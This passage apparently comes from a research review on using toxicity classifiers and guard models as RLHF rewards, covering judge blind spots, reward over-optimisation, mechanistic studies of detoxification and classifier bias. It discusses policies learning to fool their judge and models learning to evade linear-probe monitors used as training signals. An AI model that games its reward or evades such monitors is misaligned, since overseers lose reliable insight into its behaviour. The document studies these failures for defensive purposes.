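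Safety classifiers share many blind spots. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev confidently missed, and WildGuard missed 16. Lee and colleagues calculate that Llama Guard 3 would have shared only about three if the two classifiers' errors had been independent. Stronger judges did not help much. People labelled ten responses in the audit as harmful confident misses. gpt-4o-mini, which judged uncertain cases in some runs, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each, the same response.

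During training, gpt-4o-mini judged the responses Jev was uncertain about. Of these, it flagged seven of the nine that people judged harmful, but also 58.1% of the harmless ones. With this second judge, Llama ended up refusing 50% and 39% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 26% and 16% without it, and showed no clear gain on HarmBench.

### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

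Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. When the reward error is heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues doubt that the common practice of adjusting β to reach a target KL divergence would help, because a policy can exploit more extreme errors without exceeding the target.

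Lee and colleagues ran Jev's probability reward on Llama twice with a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001 and half the learning rate. The policy changed much less than in the main runs. Passed harm fell from 1.69% to 1.04% in one run and from 1.57% to 1.09% in the other, which is within the range of the main runs, so the stronger penalty did not clearly reduce the judge's blind spot. It also reduced harm less overall, with 5.9% of all responses to harmful prompts still harmful at the end, compared with 3.0% and 4.0% in the main runs.

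Stopping early works if the developer knows where the peak is, but the proxy score doesn't show it. Outside tests are noisy. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs with the probability reward, HarmBench attack success was 0.033 at step 100, 0.013 at step 200 and 0.153 at step 300. In another it was 0.163, 0.037 and 0.040 at the same steps. Stopping at step 100 would have been good for the first run and poor for the second, so Lee and colleagues recommend testing several checkpoints. The point at which a policy starts to fool the judge is no better as a signal, because in 33 of Wang's 42 runs it came before the policy's accuracy during training had peaked.

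Developers can also retrain the scorer on the policy's latest outputs, as Dai and colleagues did in each round of Safe RLHF. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds β_G d log k to the final gold score, or about 1.1 β_G d for three rounds. Fresh data corrects the errors that appear when the policy's outputs change, but it doesn't remove the part of the gain that was only noise. Developers who use an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier usually skip retraining to avoid collecting new labels.

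### Checking again when the scorer changes

A commercial judge can change between training runs. Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their offline test items with a new version of Jev for $0.14. The new version made 29 confident misses, down from 30, and again raised no confident false alarms. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset, and the old threshold of 0.93 still met the accuracy rule.

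Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the old threshold as long as it passes. Reapplying the rule would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two calibration examples. They also recommend measuring passed harm again on a run trained with the new version, because offline tests can't show what a policy will do under training. Their Qwen runs used the new version, and passed harm fell in all four that had a probability reward. They advise developers who switch to a different judge to start again from the choice of threshold and finish with a new human audit.

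## What changes inside the trained model

A drop in a model's toxicity score shows that it writes abuse less often in response to a given set of prompts, but not why. Training may have removed the model's ability to produce abusive text, or it may have left that ability in place and made the model use it less often. If the ability remains, a different prompt or a little more training could bring the abuse back. To tell which happened, researchers inspect the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. They have mostly studied small models, with 355 million to 8 billion parameters, trained by DPO on pairs of texts, so their results are only indirect evidence about a large assistant trained with a live classifier reward.

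### How preference training detoxified GPT-2

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the text is toxic. The weights define a direction, and text scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction. If the probe classifies toxicity accurately, the activations contain information about toxicity, though the model doesn't necessarily use that information when it writes.

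In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using most of a set of 561,808 online comments from Jigsaw. It classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly. They then looked for parts of the network that push activations in the probe's direction.

Each of the model's 24 layers has a feed-forward block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the current activations, and a value vector, which it adds to the activations in proportion to that response. The team picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Most of those they examined made swear words or insults more likely, and one did the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations in the last layer lowered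 the average Perspective score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

Next they trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs. The preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation they had steered towards toxicity with the probe. Toxicity fell to 0.208, yet the parameters hardly changed. Every weight vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means the same direction), and the toxic value vectors were still there. The neurons that carry those vectors became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations away from the toxic neurons' keys.

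To check this, the team multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten so the neurons would respond again. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and perplexity stayed the same. They concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They suspect the KL penalty is responsible, since it discourages large changes to any part of the model.

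### The dispute over single neurons

Restoring toxicity shows that the model can still produce toxic text. It doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by suppressing those neurons, because amplifying a toxic neuron tenfold could produce abuse however the training had worked. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested on four models whether suppressing those neurons was the main mechanism. Andrew Lee, who led the GPT-2 study, is one of the co-authors.

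One study used activation patching, running the original model with chosen neurons set to their average activation after DPO. If lower activation in toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, patching those neurons should reproduce most of it. The study measured toxicity with Detoxify.

| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
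| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across almost all neurons. A neuron can lower toxicity by adding less in the toxic direction or by adding more in the opposite one. The table divides the neurons whose shifts lowered toxicity into four groups, by direction and by whether their activation was positive or negative before training. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons shifted in a way that lowered toxicity and the rest shifted in a way that raised it, so the shifts largely cancel and DPO's effect is the difference.

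Patching the four groups does better than DPO in two models, partly because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that they already knew had moved the right way. In a fairer test, which used no information from the trained model, they changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector relative to the probe. Toxicity matched DPO's in Llama and was lower in the other three models. The edited Llama reproduced slightly less of the wording of real Wikipedia text than the DPO version did.

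A third account is that toxicity lies in a few directions shared by many layers. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found that suppressing toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium lowered toxicity by less than 0.08, although amplifying them raised it quickly. Removing four of the model's 1,024 dimensions from the feed-forward weights cut toxicity from 0.480 to 0.208, and removing 45 of 4,096 in Mistral-7B cut it from 0.425 to 0.271. Removing the same number of random directions had little effect. Their method beat DPO on every model they tried, but they trained DPO on only 2,000 pairs, less than a tenth of the number the other two teams used.

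These findings can be reconciled if many neurons each add a little to the same few directions. In that case, no small set of neurons would matter much, even though a small set of directions does. Both DPO studies found that the weights barely move. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful ability as thinly masked and expect that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose it.

### How easily the toxicity returns

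If the ability to produce toxic text is only masked, a little retraining should bring it back. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned detoxified models on ten toxic examples. In GPT-2 medium detoxified with DPO, this raised toxicity from 0.224 to 0.357, which is 46% of the way back to the original 0.513. In Gemma-2B, toxicity rose from 0.244 to 0.304, or 25% of the way back. Part of each rise may be new learning from the ten examples. The detoxification also held up less well in GPT-2 than in Gemma against an automated search for prompts that provoke toxic text, which raised GPT-2's toxicity to 0.660, above the original model's, but Gemma's only to 0.269.

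Their own method, REPO, changes the activations directly. A small network learns to predict from each token's activations whether it belongs to a toxic or a clean continuation, and the language model trains to make the two indistinguishable. A KL penalty limits how much its predictions on clean text change. After the same ten examples, toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.294 in GPT-2 and from 0.215 to 0.257 in Gemma, and the prompt search had almost no effect on either. This is better than DPO, but GPT-2 still regained 29% of the toxicity it had lost.

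Techniques for erasing factual knowledge don't transfer well to toxicity. RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge, left GPT-2 at 0.363 before any attack. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also reports poor results from an RMU-like approach to toxicity, and instead uses an objective that covers several layers at once.

### Ranking responses instead of rewarding them

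The rejected texts in the GPT-2 study came from steering, but a developer with a toxicity classifier can instead build the pairs by ranking responses. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used Gemma-3-1B without safety training, because the tuned version hardly ever wrote toxic text. They sampled five responses to each of 10,000 toxic reader comments and scored them with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. The lowest-scoring response became the preferred text and the highest-scoring one became the rejected text. They then ran DPO on 70% of the pairs.

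DPO follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives the reward as β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the reward difference that preference reward models learn from, so the loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) ] − β log[ π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻) ] )

The policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward, and the classifier's number never enters the loss.

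Ranking therefore avoids several choices that a numeric reward requires. As with Quark's sorting, the form of the score doesn't matter, and the developer doesn't have to match its scale to β. Ranking also shares Quark's drawback that a pair with toxicities of 0.001 and 0.002 counts as much as a pair with 0.01 and 0.99. Before training, 23% of the Gemma model's responses were toxic. If that rate were the same for every prompt, all five responses would be clean for 27% of prompts, and their ranking would reflect tiny differences between acceptable texts. If the rate varied between prompts, more than 27% would have five clean responses.

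As with a data filter, the texts are fixed before training, which limits over-optimisation. But if the classifier scores an abusive response as very clean, the ranking still makes that response the preferred text.

### Pairs ranked by a classifier and by probes

Wehner and Fritz compared this with preference pairs ranked by linear probes on the model's own activations. They trained each probe on 500 responses labelled by the RoBERTa classifier. After DPO, they measured how well probes could still detect toxicity, using AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). They tested held-out probes, which they had trained before DPO but not used to rank the pairs, and fresh probes, which they trained on the model's activations after DPO.

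| Pairs ranked by | Toxic responses | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Both kinds of ranking reduced toxicity from 23%, and neither harmed perplexity on Wikipedia text. Judged by output scores alone, the classifier would look slightly better. However, the AUC figures indicate that the remaining toxicity would be harder to detect from the model's activations after classifier-based training.

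Wehner and Fritz had expected the opposite, since training against a detector usually makes it less reliable. They hypothesise that DPO on probe-ranked pairs requires the model to distinguish preferred from rejected responses by the features the probe uses, which creates pressure to keep those features. Pairs ranked by a text classifier create no such pressure. One difficulty with this explanation is that the probe scores the responses only once, when the pairs are made, and the DPO loss then depends only on the two texts. Any protection must therefore come from which pairs the probe selects. Perhaps it picks pairs that the model's activations already separate well, so the model can learn the preference without reorganising its activations.

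The numbers are too uncertain to settle this. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the classifier's lead over the probes is only three or four responses, well within chance. The drop from 23 toxic responses to 11 is a little more than two standard errors. If the AUC figures come from the same 100 responses, the classifier condition had only 11 toxic ones, and its AUC of 0.770 has a standard error of about 0.09. The fresh probes also did worse than the old ones there, which is odd because a fresh probe could have learned the old direction and should do at least as well given enough toxic examples. The same RoBERTa classifier ranked pairs, labelled the probes' training data and graded the final models, so abuse that it misses would go undetected at every stage.

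Even an accurate low AUC is ambiguous. The model may have hidden the signal, or there may be little toxic processing left to find. REPO is designed to produce the second result. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether probe-ranked training removes toxic reasoning or keeps it detectable while the output becomes clean.

Fine-tuning the model on toxic comments with a probe as a direct penalty raised toxic responses from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The gradient passes through the probe, so the model can learn to lower the probe's score directly. The AUC of the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, but newly trained probes reached 0.957 or more.

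### From preference pairs to a live reward

The loss of detectability may depend on the training algorithm. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms and used probes to separate preferred from rejected answers. DPO made the two harder to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, PPO left the separation about as it was, and GRPO improved it. The probes concerned general answer quality, so these results only hint that PPO or GRPO with a toxicity reward would leave toxicity easier to detect than DPO would. DPO also can't fully explain Wehner and Fritz's result, since their probe-ranked models used it too.

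The closest parallel with reinforcement learning concerns honesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a problem's answer was derivable, then applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning had altered the model's behaviour. In ten runs the probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores had shifted, and underivable problems now averaged between +2 and +13. Because the probe's original cutoff counts any positive score as derivable, it now tended to misclassify them.

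*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for harmful requests. Across four model families, probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUC on models tuned from it, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. A cutoff chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer monitoring a detoxified model with a probe would therefore have to reset the cutoff after training.

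Using the probe itself as a reward during reinforcement learning is riskier. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that models can learn to evade standard linear probes used this way. Probes that take the maximum score over a text's tokens, or that use attention to weight the tokens, were harder to evade.

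## Audits of the classifiers: bias, drift and human judgement

An experiment such as Wehner and Fritz's can't reveal the errors of its own classifier. Auditors look for those errors by comparing a classifier's scores with human labels, or by altering one feature of a text, such as a word or the dialect, to see whether the score changes. Both methods test the classifier on text that already exists. How an error affects a policy also depends on how often the policy writes the affected kind of text and how weak the KL penalty is.

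### Harmless text that scores as toxic

Words for minorities appear often in abusive comments, so a classifier trained on comments can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. In August 2017, Perspective gave "I am a woman" twice the toxicity score of "I am a man". *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports these scores and notes that the service had improved greatly three years later.

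For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The services still often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech. Google's Natural Language API, which is separate from Perspective, did worst. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

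Dialect has a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early audits. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect called it offensive less often, so part of the error comes from the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

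Using such a score as a reward penalizes harmless text about a group more than harmless text about anything else. Suppose a user asks for a wedding story. One reply features a gay couple and scores 0.30, and another features a straight couple and scores 0.05. Under the log-probability form at β = 0.1, training makes the first reply 21 times less likely relative to the second. A binary label with a threshold of 0.5 would give both replies the same reward. A reward that is flat below a threshold protects against mild bias, but it still penalizes a harmless text that scores 0.6.

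Guard models show similar gaps. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran three guard models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Guard model | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
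| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates come only from sentences that an older filter had already flagged. A blocklist of sexual words caught 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones, so some of the gap may reflect more sexual content in the sentences with transgender mentions. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text the guards flagged, but that figure is not an error rate. Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove text from a training corpus, not whether it was unsafe.

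### Hateful text that scores as clean

Implicit hate speech belittles a group without slurs or threats. *Lost in Moderation* measured how often each service missed it. The table gives Perspective's results on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

| Dataset | Content | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Reader comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.972 |
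| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.702 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Posts with implied stereotypes | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.739 |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implicit hate | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.829 |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, the dataset used in one of Jigsaw's own public competitions. On ToxiGen it missed three-quarters of the hateful text, and a reward based on its yes-or-no classification would not penalize any of that text. A reward based on the continuous score would lose less information, because Perspective's AUC of 0.829 means it still usually scored hateful text as more toxic than non-hateful text.

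The form of the score determines how strongly the classifier's ranking of replies affects the policy. If an implicit insult scores 0.10 and a harmless reply 0.02, then at β = 1 the probability form favours the harmless reply by a factor of 1.08, and the margin favours it by 5.4. But the margin also magnifies small false alarms about identity words, so choosing a form to suppress one kind of error exposes the policy more to the other.

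Toxicity classifiers can miss stereotypes altogether. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes models that, after training on a small amount of tampered data, associated African-American English with traits such as laziness. Detoxify gave low toxicity scores to outputs in which GPT-4o detected these stereotypes, so a reward based on Detoxify would not discourage them.

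### Uneven scores across languages

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and English machine translations of the same tweets. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations. In a separate sample, a few values, repeated exactly to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. GRPO learns nothing from responses with identical scores, so these repeated values would also waste some of the training.

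Classifiers can also score abusive text too low. Hartmann and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of research with Perspective, cite a 2021 test by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97.

An error that shifts every margin in a language equally cancels out of a margin reward only while all the responses to a prompt are in that language. If the policy can switch languages, training could move abuse into Hindi instead of removing it, because with the probability form at β = 0.1 the Hindi insult gains a factor of about 6,000 over the English one. Going by the German and English medians for harmless text, a margin reward at β = 1 would favour an English reply over its German equivalent by about 12 to 1, unless the helpfulness reward outweighs the difference.

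### Detoxified models and minority voices

Two studies from 2021 tested whether a biased scorer produces a biased language model. They did not cover RLHF, only data filters, fine-tuning on clean text, and decoding methods, which change the model's choice of words as it generates text. The results are still relevant to rewards, because a filter that keeps each response with probability 1 − p has the same result as the log-probability reward at β = 1.

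Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, all built on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data:

- DAPT fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier's gradient to adjust the model's activations while it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model.
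- Filtering generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic.

They then measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets, where a higher value means the model predicts the text less well. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, the comparison dialect, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity on African-American English was already about three times that on the matching white-aligned tweets. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

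That extreme setting makes the model nearly useless in any dialect, so the direction of the trend matters more than the number. As a check that does not depend on perplexity, crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. All the detoxified models did worse on African-American English, especially at staying on topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for topicality half as often on those prompts as on white-aligned ones.

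Xu and colleagues blame the training data, where annotators had labelled too much African-American English and too many identity mentions as toxic. The explanation is plausible because four quite different methods showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues did not test it directly by repeating the experiment with corrected labels.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model from scratch on web text. They trained three more versions after deleting documents that scored above a cutoff on Perspective, one version for each cutoff of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The strictest cutoff left 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM and an output filter that used their own BERT classifier. Combining the strictest cutoff with the output filter lowered the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

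The data filter raised the model's loss (its average surprise per token, in nats) on every group of texts tested, but by different amounts. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about male actors (3.412) and female actors (3.414). Filtering raised it more on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on white-aligned tweets.

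A large bias can have little effect on the loss, though. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts every text with probability at least ε raises the loss by at most −ln(ε)/n per token on a text of n tokens. A filter that accepted each text about female actors with a probability of only 1% would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token.

The same argument applies to a reward between 0 and 1, where the cap of exp(1/β) limits the increase in loss to 1/(βn) per token for a reply of n tokens. At β = 0.1 and n = 100, a harmless reply could become about 22,000 times rarer while the loss rose by only 0.1 per token. Developers who want to know whether a policy still writes about a group should therefore count how often it does so.

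### What people thought of the flagged text

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations per model, with at least three of 49 annotators judging each one. They deliberately over-sampled high-scoring continuations and reweighted them afterwards. On average, human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so detoxification reduced toxicity as judged by people.

Human ratings and Perspective scores diverged for texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, people considered most of these texts harmless. DeepMind's own summary of the study (2021) shows that the average human toxicity rating for these texts fell to near zero, while Perspective's average score stayed around 0.85. Identity words were a common cause of the disagreement. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

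Base rates explain part of this. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of abusive text and 1% of harmless text. If 4% of a policy's responses are abusive, 79% of the flags are correct. If training cuts the abuse to 0.1%, only 8% of the flags are correct. From then on, most of the penalty falls on harmless text. Under GRPO that penalty can still be large, because the algorithm rescales each group's rewards. These false alarms are a reason to stop training early even if the policy never learns to fool the classifier.

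People and classifier also disagreed about dialect. Welbl and colleagues prompted the models with tweets:

| Model and measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, toxicity probability by Perspective | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Filtered model, toxicity probability by Perspective | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Standard model, average human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered model, average human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

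The human ratings don't show the gap between dialects that Perspective's scores do. But with 100 samples per cell and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, they can't rule out a small difference. Perspective's gap is also for the worst of 25 continuations, which the ratings don't measure. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

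### Newer tests of reward models

More recent studies come closer to RLHF, but they examine preference reward models and do not train a policy. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 such models on a standard benchmark, in its original mainstream English and in a rule-based translation into African-American English. Accuracy at predicting the preferred answer was 4 points lower on average in the translated version.

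All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of the same answer. On pairs in which people wrote both versions, six models scored the mainstream text higher, nine scored the African-American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The translation rules may therefore have caused some of the first result, since speakers of the dialect rated the translations only moderately natural. The human-written pairs had a weakness too, because the models scored them without a prompt.

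Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, kept the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the effects were small and their direction varied with the topic. These differences would do little harm during training, because GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, and PPO compares it with a prediction for that prompt. However, a penalty on the dialect of the answer, like the one in the benchmark comparison by Mire and colleagues, would teach a policy to avoid that dialect.

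A policy may pick up only part of a scorer's bias. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an artificial preference in a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning. The preference measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward model on two datasets, and 0.08 and 0.12 in the policy, or 17% and 23% as much. The share would probably differ with a toxicity score and a weaker KL penalty. Faal and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would train two policies on scorers that differ only in their bias and compare what each writes about the affected groups.

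### A scorer that changes or disappears

A classifier's errors may also change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. Perspective now scored about 11,000 prompts as toxic, down 49% from about 22,000. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. The texts were the same, so the drop came from Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective.

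Rescoring also changed 24 places in the rankings of HELM, a public benchmark that had listed 37 language models by the share of their outputs that Perspective classified as toxic. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method only months old, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 with no change to its outputs.

Such a change would be worse for a reward function in the middle of a run than for a benchmark. Under PPO, the model that predicts rewards would still be fitted to the old scores. If the new version scored everything as cleaner, almost every response would beat its predicted reward and become more likely for no good reason. GRPO compares responses scored at the same moment, so a uniform shift in reward would cancel, but a change in how responses rank would not. With either algorithm, the average reward would jump, and the developer might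 mistake the change in the scorer for an improvement in the policy.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The same precaution works in training. If the scores of a few hundred fixed texts change between two checkpoints, the scorer has changed. Lee and colleagues similarly rescored their test items with the new version of Jev.

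Training runs cannot use Perspective after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for larger quotas in February 2026. At the usual limit of one query per second, a run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, needs more than 21 hours to get its 76,800 scores.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive allows historical comparisons, but it doesn't include scores for the new text a policy writes. A developer could train a classifier on the archive to imitate Perspective, but it would inherit Perspective's biases and match its scores only approximately on unfamiliar text. It will be impossible to replicate the published Perspective runs exactly.

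### One tool that labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular use of Perspective in the 241 papers they surveyed. Researchers trained new classifiers and detoxification methods on Perspective's scores, then evaluated the results against Perspective or against benchmarks labelled with it. Developers also used it to filter training text for language models. A model that shares Perspective's errors scores well in these evaluations because the standard contains the same errors.

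Using the score as a reward also brings the classifier's errors into training. Evaluating the policy with a different classifier can repeat those errors if both classifiers learned from the same labels. A policy trained on Detoxify and evaluated with Perspective, for example, is held to Jigsaw's definition of toxicity both times.

Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor, from a citable version for every result to funding that does not depend on one company. They want the tool to be independent of the systems it evaluates and to state which concept it measures and where that concept stops applying. It should accept context, such as who is speaking to whom, and its developers should validate each language separately. The score should reflect how many people would call a text toxic instead of how confident the model is. Welbl and colleagues had already come close to meeting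 that last requirement by training their BERT filter on the fraction of annotators who found each comment toxic.

Until such a tool exists, Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models with clear versions, disclose the prompt of any language model used as a judge, and rely on human labels where possible.

### Objections to the alternatives, and replies

Hartmann and colleagues don't think any available classifier meets their requirements for both versioning and a clearly stated concept. Detoxify covers only seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. When Detoxify is used as a reward, however, anyone can store its exact weights next to the trained model and run them again years later, which was never possible with Perspective. This makes the training run reproducible, but it doesn't remove the classifier's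 bias.

Training a classifier to separate identity from insult addresses the bias directly. Welbl and colleagues thought less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off between low toxicity and coverage of minorities, while Xu and colleagues judged the debiasing methods of 2021 far from perfect. Checking such a classifier raises the circularity problem again. *BiasGRPO* (2026) presents a RoBERTa reward model for social bias, trained on language models' judgements of 9,000 sets of four sentences. The paper uses Perspective's "identity attack" score as the yardstick and acknowledges the risk of circularity.

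OpenAI's moderation service is free and has a fixed list of 13 categories. Users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change without warning, as Perspective's did. The control set is the only defence, and it can detect a change but not reverse it. A developer who needs a fixed reward for a long training run has little reason to choose this service over a stored model.

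A guard model's written policy can allow a quoted slur in a history lesson. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity, and that people version prompts no more carefully than they version models. The objection is serious for a shared research tool but weaker for a reward, because a developer who picks any scorer is already choosing a definition, and a written one is easier to inspect and criticise. Storing the prompt with the weights addresses the versioning problem.

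However, a guard with a written policy may still apply it unevenly. The three guards in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues came from different organisations and followed different lists of harms, yet all flagged the same groups more often. But they often disagreed about individual sentences. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, while Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.30 with Qwen3Guard and 0.34 with MD-Judge. Changing the guard used in the reward would therefore change what the trained model learns to avoid.

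Human panels have different blind spots from a classifier's. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A developer can recruit raters from the groups concerned and tell them the likely dialect of a text. In the 2019 study, annotators who were told the likely dialect were less likely to call the text offensive.

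Panels are too slow to score every response in a run, so developers have to choose which ones they read. Raters who read only flagged text find false alarms, as they did for Welbl and colleagues, but miss implicit hate that the classifier scores as clean. To look for it, they have to read a random sample of low-scoring responses. If they read 300 and recognise no abuse, the developer can be about 95% confident that they would recognise abuse in fewer than 1% of low-scoring responses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 and recognise none.
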